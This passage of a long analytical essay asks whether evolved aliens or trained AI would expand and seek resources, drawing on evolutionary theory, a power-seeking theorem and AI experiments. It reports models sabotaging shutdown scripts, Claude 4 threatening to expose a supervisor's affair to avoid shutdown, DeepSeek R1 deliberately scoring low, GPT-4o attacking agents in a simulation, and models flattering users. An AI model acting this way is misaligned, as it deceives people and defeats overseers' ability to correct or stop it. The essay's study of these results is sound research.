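Creatures with this history might well be restless when young, but that restlessness probably wouldn't lead them to travel to other stars. Their ancestors' journeys usually ended somewhere much like the place they had left, with breathable air and food. Tooby and Cosmides write that an individual's evolved psychology "meets the present only as a version of the past", and nothing in the past of a planet-bound species resembles crossing light-years of vacuum.

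Samuelson and Swinkels give another reason for doubt by arguing that selection can favour desires that depend on what is within reach. They use this to explain why cashews are hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. A planet around another star seems more like the cashews in the pantry, so aliens would probably go there only if they had thought of a reason to.

### The case for competition everywhere

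Writers have long assumed that evolved aliens would expand. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, for example, the Martians face extinction and colonize Earth as a new ecological niche (*Why Darwin Needs ET*, Nautilus, 2016).

To give such guesses a better basis, evolutionary biologists point out that natural selection needs only heritable differences in success, not DNA or even carbon. It is also the only process we know of that produces things that look designed without a designer. Any alien more complicated than a self-copying molecule should therefore have evolved by natural selection or been designed by something that did.

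This is a good argument about how aliens would come to exist. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, Kershenbaum (2020) extends it to how they would behave. Life needs energy, and because energy is unevenly distributed, living things have to look for it. Kershenbaum argues that predation is universal because selection for acquiring as much energy as possible is so strong. Predation gives animals a reason to cooperate. He expects game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to apply to conflict and cooperation on any planet.

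Kershenbaum is careful about how much detail such arguments can supply. He says a biologist can predict that a chicken will look for seeds, but not which seeds. By the same standard, we can predict that aliens will seek energy, but it's much harder to predict how much they will regard as enough. An animal that uses more energy on a hunt than it gets from the prey will leave fewer descendants, so selection favours a tendency to acquire energy when the gain exceeds the energy used, in the conditions the species has lived in.

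In a 2021 Nautilus interview, *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules*, Kershenbaum found it hard to imagine a society that could travel between stars but chose not to, because he didn't think its scientists and engineers would accept that choice. His argument relies on curiosity, though, which a few probes might satisfy without the society building anything that dims a star.

In the same interview, he rejected the idea that aliens would come to colonize us. He said the strongest evidence was that we don't see a galactic empire or a sky full of spaceships, and he thought advanced civilizations would probably have lost their fear of being dominated. But he also suspected that technological civilizations don't last long, which would explain the empty sky even if their motives hadn't changed.

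### Arguing from one biosphere

All the evidence for these universal laws comes from Earth. Kershenbaum quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that for all we know biology is "mundane and provincial", meaning that life on Earth may be one special case among many. Kershenbaum replies that the laws of nature are the same everywhere and that we only have to choose biological laws that are equally general. Natural selection is probably general enough, but a law about what intelligent species want would need much more support.

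The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris took opposite sides in a related dispute about the history of life. Gould thought that if we could replay it from an early point, small accidents would lead to very different creatures. Conway Morris emphasized how often separate lineages evolve similar solutions, which biologists call convergent evolution (distinct from instrumental convergence). Eye-like organs, for example, have evolved at least 40 times. They seem fairly likely to evolve on any well-lit planet with life, although the 40 cases aren't fully independent, since all those lineages share a common ancestor and much of their biochemistry.

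Technological intelligence, by contrast, has evolved only once, and it took about 3.5 billion years. Dolphins are intelligent and have complex alliances, but Kershenbaum thinks they will never develop technology because they have no hands and no need for it. We therefore have a sample of one for the motives of technological species. Even if we count humans as expansionist, we can infer little about the rest. If we treat humans as a random draw from all technological species, our case rules out only expansionist shares below 5%, by the usual 95% standard.

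Whether an alien civilization expands could depend heavily on accidents of ancestry. Humans descend from social omnivores that ranged over wide areas. An intelligent species descended from solitary ambush hunters, or from reef animals that settle in one spot for life, would also have evolved under competition for energy, but it might have different attitudes to travel and to how much is enough. Defenders of universal biology can reply that such creatures would be less likely to develop technology. That may be true, but we cannot check it because humans are the only technological species we know of.

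### When restraint evolves

Selection does produce several kinds of restraint, as the commenter in the early online debate suggested it might, but each depends on particular conditions.

Restraint towards relatives evolves when

r × b > c,

where c is what the creature gives up, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, roughly the share of genes they have in common through recent descent. This is Hamilton's rule, from work that William Hamilton published in 1964. If leaving some food costs me one unit and gives my neighbour three, restraint pays in evolutionary terms when the neighbour is a full sibling (r = 1/2), but not when the neighbour is a half-sibling (r = 1/4).

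The cells of a body are an extreme case of reproductive restraint. A skin cell can give up reproducing because the body's sperm or egg cells carry the same genes. Some biologists therefore expect complex aliens, like complex life on Earth, to consist of parts that once reproduced separately and no longer do, with something that keeps the parts' interests aligned. If they're right, this kind of restraint exists wherever complex life does. But it operates within a body or colony, and makes that body or colony better at competing with others.

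Reciprocity can produce restraint between unrelated creatures if they are likely to meet again. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b, and each creature stops helping a partner that fails to help in return. Selection can maintain this behavior if the probability of another meeting is greater than c/b, which is one in three when b is three times c. The creatures also have to recognize each other and remember what happened, and Kershenbaum thinks keeping track of such relationships contributed greatly to the evolution of human intelligence.

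Respect for territory can evolve even between creatures that never meet again. Suppose two animals contest a piece of land worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by C. If everyone follows the rule "fight if you own the land, retreat if you don't", and each is the owner half the time, the average payoff is V/2. An animal among them that always fights gains V when it is the owner. When it isn't, it has to fight and wins half the time, so it averages (V − C)/2. Its overall average is V/2 + (V − C)/4, which is less than V/2 whenever C is greater than V. With V = 2 and C = 10, the animals that follow the rule average 1 and the one that always fights averages −1.

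It's harder for selection to produce restraint that benefits strangers. When creatures mix at random, one that leaves resources for others bears the whole loss, while any of them can benefit, including those that take everything they can, so the takers spread. The same thing has happened in experiments with microbes, where non-cooperative "cheats" spread in groups whose members weren't clones.

Evolved restraint therefore mostly benefits relatives, regular partners and existing owners, and an uninhabited star system is none of these. Respect for territory would discourage a civilization from conquering its neighbours, but not from settling empty space. Reciprocity would also be difficult over long distances, since two civilizations a thousand light-years apart would wait two thousand years for each reply.

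Selection could still lead to wider restraint by accident. A taste that evolved for ripe fruit now extends to sweets, and a strong respect for others' property might similarly extend to planets that nobody owns. Culture can also widen restraint, much faster than genes can. People already preserve some land as wilderness even though they could profit from using it. These possibilities give the commenter's suggestion some support, but we can't say how common they would be, and such a custom would have to last millions of years to explain why a civilization's galaxy remained untouched.

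### Drives and reasoning together

Suppose we found an evolved civilization that could expand, and we could see what it had done. Samuelson and Swinkels' inequality, y + δ > 0, can help us interpret what we saw. Let "accepting" now mean founding colonies. Then y is the direct liking or dislike of expansion that evolution has left in these beings, and δ is their estimate of how much expansion would help with their other goals. Instrumental convergence is a claim about δ, but from a distance we could see only whether the sum was positive.

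If an alien civilization expanded, a built-in drive might explain it without instrumental reasoning. If it stayed home despite having both a drive and an instrumental reason to expand, that would seem to count heavily against instrumental convergence. Suppose, for illustration, that drives alone would lead 80% of capable civilizations to expand, and that drives together with instrumental reasoning would lead 98% to expand. Someone who was 50% confident that instrumental reasoning has this effect should become only 55% confident after seeing one civilization expand, but should drop to 9% after seeing one stay home.

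Evolved restraint would make a civilization that stayed home weaker evidence against an instrumental push to expand. Suppose that, with such restraint, 60% of capable civilizations would stay home without the push and 40% would stay home even with it. Finding one that had stayed home would then lower a 50% belief in the push only to 40%. What we should conclude about AI therefore depends both on what these civilizations did and on whether evolution had inclined them toward expansion or restraint.

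| What the aliens do | What evolution inclined them to do | What it would imply for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | Expand | Little, because the drive could explain it and an AI might not have the drive |
| Expand | Hold back | Reasoning probably overcame the restraint, so an AI with similar reasons and no such restraint would be likely to expand too |
| Stay home | Expand | Expansion may be less useful or more costly than the convergence thesis suggests, for machines as well |
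| Stay home | Hold back | Little, because the restraint could explain it and an AI might not have the restraint |

The argument that AI won't expand because aliens stay at home depends on the third row, which has a weakness. The final goals of evolved beings are largely the proxies that selection gave them, and a technologically advanced civilization might satisfy those proxies without leaving home, much as people use contraception to have sex without having children. Its members could compete for status in simulated worlds and power all their pleasures with one star. Expansion would then do little for their goals, so δ would be small even though they reasoned perfectly well, and we could conclude little about an AI with an unlimited goal.

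To know which row we were in, we would need evidence about the aliens' inclinations apart from whether they had expanded, and their conduct might offer some. A drive tends to persist where it is no longer useful, as it did for the Efe smokers, so a civilization that collected stars it never used would probably be following one. A civilization that passed over pleasant planets to build collectors around the most useful stars would look more like one that had decided to expand by reasoning. However, it might never be possible to separate drives from reasoning completely. Tooby and Cosmides argue that even conscious planning depends on categories that evolution shaped, so a plan to expand could itself partly reflect old drives.

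Universal biology can't settle the question from first principles either. If Kershenbaum is right that selection for acquiring energy is strong everywhere, most aliens have an appetite for energy, which makes the cases in the first and third rows more likely. But their overall inclination to expand also depends on how easily that appetite is satisfied, how attached they are to home, and any restraint their culture has added, and the theory gives little basis for predicting these.

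The table's last column also depends on the AI. Developers may have trained restraint into an artificial agent even though it didn't evolve, and training may also have happened to give it a drive to acquire resources.

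## Does gradient-based training produce the same drives as evolution?

A network can acquire a drive that its developers never intended, just as squirrels came to hide nuts without understanding winter. How likely training is to produce a drive to expand depends on how it compares with natural selection. The last column of the table shows whether each feature makes such a drive more or less likely in a trained network than in an evolved creature.

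| Feature | Natural selection | Gradient-based training | Built-in drive to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | A genome, which then builds a brain | Every parameter in the network | Less likely |
| How much each step can teach | A few bits per generation | A correction to every parameter for each batch of examples | Could go either way |
| What counts as success | Leaving descendants | Good predictions, good answers or finished tasks | Less likely, unless the tasks reward gathering resources |
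| Whether the thing itself must survive or reproduce | Yes | No | Much less likely |
| Who chooses the criterion | Nobody | The engineers | Depends on what they choose |
| How long a success must last | Over generations | Until the end of the task | Less likely, though longer tasks narrow the gap |

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a genome has to build a whole brain from very little information. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. A genome can't list every situation in which more food or land would help, and a general appetite for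 them takes less information to encode. A network has room for many separate habits, such as requesting more memory when a program runs out, and can do well in training without a general drive to acquire resources. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions, but they think this bias is much weaker than in natural selection.

Selection also accumulates information slowly. If one offspring in eight reproduces, selection has narrowed the possibilities to an eighth, which is three bits of information. Sexual reproduction can raise this limit because it tests many combinations of genes at once. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter with each batch, so training could create a drive far faster than selection. It could also remove a drive quickly if engineers noticed and penalized it.

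Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that most of what animals learn is lost when they die. The members of a generation go through billions of learning steps between them, but the balance of inherited traits shifts only slightly. He concludes that evolution is a bad analogy for how AI training produces capabilities. The same point matters for motives, because animals inherit built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, and each animal starts learning from those again. AI developers write the scoring rule themselves, and the network starts training from random parameters, with nothing like hunger or thirst.

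### When survival doesn't count

Eric Drexler, who also co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, has emphasized the fourth feature in the table the most. He published his essay in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* and revised it in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*. Every living animal comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so evolution selected for self-preservation before anything else. Developers select parameters, network designs and training methods for task performance, not for a system's own persistence. An AI system can also sit unused for a year and then resume working, so it doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence.

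The time limit on success has a similar effect. A squirrel that hides nuts in autumn benefits in winter, and its descendants benefit after that. In training, the score is final when the task ends. An agent that finishes a programming task with a spare server and a full bank account scores no better than one that finishes with neither, unless the developers chose to count those things. As Drexler says, a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play often, or at all.

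He compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, because in both cases people choose which traits to select for. Breeders have made cattle docile and dogs friendly, often leaving them less able to survive in the wild. The comparison may understate how much AI training differs from evolution, because breeders started with wild animals that already had fears and appetites. But the comparison is reassuring only if developers choose well. A company that trained an agent to make as much money as possible would be deliberately selecting for acquisitiveness.

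### What the two processes share

Despite these differences, evolution and gradient-based training both shape what a mind wants only through its behavior. Any motive that produces the right results can be reinforced, so both processes can instill a proxy that later stops leading to the target, as the taste for sugar did.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest flattery as an AI example. Developers often trained language models to give answers that users approved of, and users tend to approve of praise. Some models seem to have acquired something like an impulse to flatter, which they followed even with users who were losing touch with reality. A system that wanted to help would praise people when praise was useful. The training data didn't clearly distinguish helping people from getting them to say they had been helped.

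Training on longer tasks could reward behavior that, unlike flattery, is related to expansion. Suppose an agent can ask for administrator access before it starts work. It succeeds in 80% of attempts with access and 50% without, and at first it asks half the time, so its average is 65%. A common form of training makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than average. Attempts with access do 15 points better than average, so training makes the agent ask more often, until it almost always does. An agent could learn to seek money or extra computing power in the same way. If the developers deducted 40 points for taking unnecessary access, attempts with access would average 40, compared with 50 without it, and the agent would learn not to ask.

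An agent trained without the deduction might have learned to like having access, to understand that access helps with this sort of task, or to acquire access by habit when certain cues appear. All three would earn the same score. Only the first is a built-in drive, and only it would make an agent keep collecting access it had no use for. Samuelson and Swinkels's model suggests that a drive is most useful when an agent can't foresee the benefits of an action. A capable network often could foresee them, but networks aren't capable at the start of training. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence built by gradient descent would first go through a stage with many shallow drives and inherit a mixture of misdirected goals from it.

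*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a less direct route. If a system already had a broad, unwanted goal and understood that its supervisors penalize bad behaviour, it would behave well in training because that served its goal. Its high scores would then reinforce the goal. Once it noticed that training had ended, it might seek power more openly. This account explains how training could strengthen such a goal, but it doesn't give a reason to expect the goal to appear.

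### Goals compatible with training

Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so we could ask what most of them would lead an agent to do afterwards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call these training-compatible goals. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Getting the coin and reaching the end were therefore both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

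They use the kind of model that Turner and colleagues used, in which a goal assigns a reward to every state. After training, the agent arrives in a state it has never seen and can either shut down or continue. Shutdown gives its reward, r_off, only once. If the agent continues, it can reach other new states, some of which it can visit again and again. Let r be the reward for one such state, and V the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. For a state that the agent can enter immediately and never leave,

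V = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

The proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Take any goal under which shutting down is best. Then r_off must be at least V × r, since otherwise the agent would do better by returning to the other state repeatedly.
2. If V is greater than 1, it follows that r_off is greater than r.
3. Swap the two rewards. The other state is now worth V × r_off in total, while shutdown is worth only r, so shutting down is no longer best.
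4. The agent saw neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training as well as the old one did.

If the agent can revisit n states in this way, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour continuing. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is 90% for nine states and 99% for ninety-nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result and ask for more work on how likely they are to hold:

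- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible goals, each being equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high, so the agent is patient.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training.

The random draw is the hardest assumption to accept, because it implies that nothing the agent learned about familiar states carries over to new ones. Even if developers had trained an agent to accept shutdown in a thousand settings, the theorem would still give n/(n + 1) for the next setting if the shutdown state and its alternatives there were all new. Real networks do apply what they learned to new states, although often not in the way their developers intended. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal, but it ran to the end of the level, as it had in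 training, rather than to a random place.

The result is also about avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without expanding into space. Adding distance to the model shows how much patience expansion would require. With γ at 0.99, a state that takes more than about 460 steps to reach has a V below 1 even if the agent could stay there forever, so it doesn't count towards n. If a step is a year and the agent travels at 1% of the speed of light, it could reach only the nearest star system in that time. An agent would have to be much more patient to have a reason to care about the rest of the galaxy.

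The proof doesn't require gradient descent. We could apply the theorem to an alien species, under the same assumptions, by listing the goals that fit everything its ancestors did on their home planet and treating its first starships as the new situation. If many evolved species turned out to accept shutdown or something like it in new situations, we should doubt that goals are ever a random draw in this sense, including in AI systems.

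### The case against a drive for dominance

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. The two seem to go together because intelligence helped our ancestors win social contests. But intelligence is a means to an end, and it no more creates a desire to dominate than horns do. Natural selection gave animals their survival instincts. AI systems never went through it, so Zador and LeCun concluded that these systems can serve whatever goals people set for them.

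Zador and LeCun cite other intelligent animals to argue that intelligence doesn't require a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans are mostly solitary. These examples support the claim, but they also weaken the contrast between evolved animals and AI. If natural selection can produce intelligent creatures with little interest in dominance, evolved aliens needn't be domineering either.

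Zador and LeCun's argument applies mainly to built-in drives. The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't depend on a survival instinct, a point the computer scientist Stuart Russell meant to illustrate with his remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Their claim that AI will serve the goals we set also assumes that training reliably produces those goals, and the CoinRun agent is a small example of how training can fail to do so.

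In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the case for instrumental convergence relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". A chess program has the goal of checkmate in a loose sense, but it won't resist being unplugged one move before winning. He proposes giving AI systems goals that are conditional and limited in time, such as doing a task only while they are running and always subject to further instructions. He suggests that developers could also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero.

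In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that an evolved creature has a bundle of drives that it keeps in every setting, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, while a program's goals are narrow and depend on context. On Boudry's account, even genes have interests in a sense, because what they do affects how many copies of them there will be, but a deployed language model has no such stake in whether it deceives anyone. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, similarly distinguishes organisms, which use energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, from current AI systems, which pursue only the ends that others assign. He is not entirely reassured by this, because he thinks digital systems could acquire a strong biological style of agency even without high intelligence.

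Boudry's chess example is weaker evidence than it seems. Within the game, the program behaves as the convergence thesis predicts. It protects its king and tends to win material, because extra pieces are useful for almost any plan. It ignores the plug because its calculations cover only the game. An agent that works with servers, passwords and bank accounts does have things like the plug in its world. Boudry says language models just sit there when nobody is asking them anything, but a reader replied that agents now pursue goals for an hour or more and that this period is growing quickly.

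Conditional goals could work, because an agent that wanted to do its task only while running would have no reason to prevent a shutdown. But it is hard to train a network to have exactly that goal. Giving zero reward for resistance affects the score only in situations that training covers, and the network's behavior elsewhere depends on how it generalizes from them. Boudry makes one exception, for AI systems that compete and reproduce without human supervision.

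Drexler's position is more limited than the title of his first version suggested. He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, that training by reward or on human behaviour can make them protect themselves, and that the convergence arguments are correct when their conditions hold. One condition is that the system acts on final goals rather than just reasoning about them. He says AI systems needn't meet this condition, because people could divide even very large projects among systems that plan, evaluate or carry out limited tasks, with humans making the decisions. He also argues that he needs to show only that some such designs exist, while his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous.

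That divides the burden fairly if the question is whether safe AI is possible. To predict what AI systems will be like, we need to know which designs developers will choose, and an agent that needs no human decisions may be cheaper to run.

### Less appetite and less restraint

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with these writers that training differs deeply from evolution, but they expect advanced AI to be far more dangerous. They emphasize differences that affect kindness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a model. Someone who sees a rock land on another person's foot imagines the pain and winces. On this account, sympathy began as a side effect of this shortcut, which worked because both brains were of the same kind. An AI system doesn't start with a human brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike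 itself.

They make a similar argument about honesty. Genes had too little room to store a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes produced people who cared about honesty itself. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a model, so it could produce honest-looking behaviour in a model that doesn't care about honesty.

They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us. Even so, they think such concern is much more likely to arise in an alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI trained on text and artificial problems. This resembles the suggestion from the early online debate that evolved agents would be the most likely to hold back.

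An AI system that lacks evolved restraint can be dangerous even without an evolved appetite. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to end up with strange goals that nobody chose, and to destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing them. Good behaviour during training doesn't reassure them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used human evolution to argue that an AI that mostly does what we want in training might not do what we want at all once it became more capable.

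In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent expands if y + δ > 0, where y is its direct liking or dislike of expansion and δ is the expected benefit to its other goals. Without natural selection, an AI would inherit neither an appetite for expansion nor a reluctance to expand, so y may be close to zero and the outcome would depend almost entirely on δ. That could be large for an agent with an unlimited goal, but it would be zero for the systems Drexler recommends, which have no lasting goals of their own. Drexler and the two pessimists therefore agree on much of the comparison with evolution. They disagree about whether developers will build systems that pursue lasting goals, which we can't learn from the comparison.

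The contrast also suggests an argument from the empty sky. According to *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, optimists have argued that evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy might threaten us but intelligence we make ourselves would not. An optimist could add that if even creatures shaped by a struggle for survival stay home, machines with no such history should be even less likely to leave. This inference would be good if expansion were no more useful to the machines than to the aliens. Suppose the aliens have a mild liking for expansion, y = 0.2, but stay home because they see it as a net cost to their other goals, δ = −0.3. A machine with no liking for expansion would also stay home if it had the same δ, but if it had an unlimited goal, its δ might be +0.3, and it would expand.

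### Motives learned from human text

Language models complicate this because they learn from text that evolved beings wrote. To predict the next line of an ambitious politician's diary, a network has to represent what an ambitious person would probably think and do. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel. People value their own survival and often want power and money, and a model that has learned to predict them can produce similar behaviour in contexts that prompt it. Drexler thinks these patterns are easier to change than an animal's basic drives because they depend on context.

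Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that learning to predict people makes a network like them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. Learning this wouldn't make her drunk, and if she did get drunk, her predictions would get worse. Similarly, a network that can predict both a conqueror and a monk needn't want what either wants.

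This is a good reason not to assume that a predictor shares the motives it predicts, but developers usually train the network further to act as one fairly consistent character. An agent that is only playing an empire builder still builds an empire if it has the means. Boudry regards models' displays of self-preservation as role-play, yet he thinks their ability to imitate deceptive people is reason enough not to give current agents unrestricted access to our emails and bank accounts.

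The argument about the actress also applies equally to good and bad motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would imitate kindness without being kind. By the same reasoning, a model that talked like a conqueror would have no real ambition. If imitation does pass on motives, it could pass on restraint as well as appetite, because human text contains both. People have written about conquest and gold rushes, but also about nature reserves, vows of poverty and respect for other people's land. Human text could therefore supply some of the restraint that Yudkowsky and Soares think training leaves out.

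*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that a system trained to imitate humans is very unlikely to take total control of humanity and then let it die out. No human has ever had total control, and very few people who had it would accept human extinction. The argument is more convincing about extinction than about expansion. Nobody has settled another star system, but nobody has been able to, and many people in history took more land when they could. We also have no record of anyone using the powers of an advanced AI, so a system with those powers would have no human example to copy.

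Today's language models seem closer to evolved agents than designed agents in general are. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, so it had no way to pick up human ambition. A language model has at least learned what evolved beings want and how they pursue it. The similarity is mostly in behaviour, since a model can write about hunger without having a body that needs food. It could fade if developers relied less on human text and more on scoring finished tasks.

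However, the evolved beings that models learn from are human. If nearly all intelligent species want more energy than they have, human writing will reflect that, and alien behavior could tell us something about it. If humans are unusually fond of frontiers, models could learn that from us, and alien behavior would not help us predict it. In either case, humans are a better sample than aliens for this purpose, because we can read what the models read and we know a good deal about how people behave when they get the chance to expand.

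Alien AI systems would share this connection only if they were also trained on records of their makers' lives, and they would then learn their makers' motives, which might be very different from ours. A species that valued staying at home might build machines with the same preference. Their galaxy would look empty, but that would tell us little about machines trained on human writing. If the aliens designed their machines in some other way, or trained them entirely on artificial tasks, the machines might have no more in common with living things than AlphaGo Zero did.

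## What do experiments on AI systems show about these drives?

Alien civilizations aren't available for testing, but AI systems are. Researchers have put language models in situations where resisting shutdown, taking resources or deceiving people would be useful, and counted how often the models did so. A count doesn't reveal the cause, and there are at least three possibilities:

- The model may reason instrumentally, working out that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off.
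- Training may have given it a built-in drive to stay on, which it follows even when staying on is no use.
- It may be imitating human text, in which people and fictional machines usually try to stay alive.

The instrumental convergence thesis describes only the first of the three causes. Each cause would lead to different behaviour when researchers change the situation, so we can usually learn more from the comparison conditions in these experiments than from the headline rates.

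### Resistance to shutdown

In the best-known tests, from the research group Palisade, a model solves maths problems that it requests one at a time from a computer. Partway through, the model receives a message that its next request will shut it down. It can make the request and accept the shutdown, or interfere with the shutdown script and keep working.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the results for thirteen leading models of the time. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else. Newer models have since replaced all three.

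Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also now superseded, with 1,000 runs in each condition. A run counted as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, so even pausing to look at the files counted as noncompliance.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
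| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes only after it has finished the task | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative. A model with a built-in survival drive should resist most when it faces permanent replacement, and should still resist after finishing its work. Gemini resisted in neither condition. The rule for null results that the galaxy surveys used gives 95% confidence that its rate of resistance in each was below about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with about 500 runs each.

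Google DeepMind concluded that the model resisted because its instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked for both the maths and the shutdown without making clear which mattered more. In some failed runs, the model stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small independent replication in which o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with clearer instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

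A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that ambiguous instructions are not an alternative explanation to instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that the model resisted because a shutdown would have stopped it from finishing, which is the reasoning the thesis describes, and that clear instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. Another commenter replied that a model might protect itself to finish one assigned task without having a general tendency to preserve itself, and saw evidence only of the former. One of the people behind the original tests also attributed the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks, and said they had never claimed that the models wanted to survive.

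The two sides therefore agree on most of what happened. In Samuelson and Swinkels's inequality, y + δ > 0, let "accepting" now mean staying switched on. The tests suggest that y, the direct liking for staying on, was close to zero. The expected benefit, δ, was positive until the task was finished, then fell to zero. An agent that cared only about its task would behave similarly up to a point, but it would also ignore a clear order to stop. Most of these models obeyed such orders, so following instructions evidently mattered to them as well.

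Thorstad doesn't dispute that future systems may sometimes resist shutdown. He doubts that we can learn much from these tests about situations in which a system's actions would cause a catastrophe, since nothing in the maths task could do serious harm. He also points out that one model, Grok 4, accounted for most of the resistance that remained after a clear request. That fairly describes the later conditions, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted in most runs until the researchers told them not to.

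Thorstad also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, warn against test environments that supply both a bad action and a reason for it, because the model may only be responding to the cue. The emails come close to supplying both, and a model trained on human stories could probably guess what usually happens next.

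Gerson and Aditya also describe an experiment in which apparent self-preservation almost disappeared. DeepSeek R1 read a document saying that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, its developers would make it unlearn some abilities instead of deploying it. R1 could get nearly every question right, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested it thought the user wanted a low score. Two revised versions of the test, which made the user's intentions clearer, cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero, although *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a companion post, draws a less confident conclusion about o3 because its full reasoning wasn't available.

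These revisions changed the user's apparent wishes, but they also made the document longer and marked the threat as something models should ignore or would not see. A weak preference for being deployed might therefore have disappeared along with the confusion.

### Survival in a simulated world

The shutdown tests all gave the model a task, but Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, mostly left it out. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid, and let eight language models control the agents. Every action used energy, and an agent that ran out died. The instructions explained how to gather food, share it, reproduce and attack, but set no goal.

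In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami also ran the test with one added sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

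Another test did give the models a task, which was to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it crossed a deadly poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time on both routes.

All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials in each condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Avoiding the poison also doesn't necessarily show a survival instinct, because an agent may avoid it only because dying on the way would stop it from bringing back the treasure.

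Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as a sign that its aggression elsewhere reflected a genuine instinct. But imitation would produce the same pattern, since people write differently about starving and about playing a game. They also instructed each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages the model to play a human-like character. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human text, which they describe as full of survival reasoning. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because they didn't test an agent that had never learned from such text.

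One result bears more directly on expansion. When food was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, agents controlled by GPT-4.1-mini settled in the richest areas, while those controlled by GPT-4o kept exploring. Moving used twice as much energy as staying still, so the exploring had no obvious use. We would expect this from a built-in drive, but it could also be a habit of doing something whenever prompted for an action.

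### Does reinforcement learning strengthen these tendencies?

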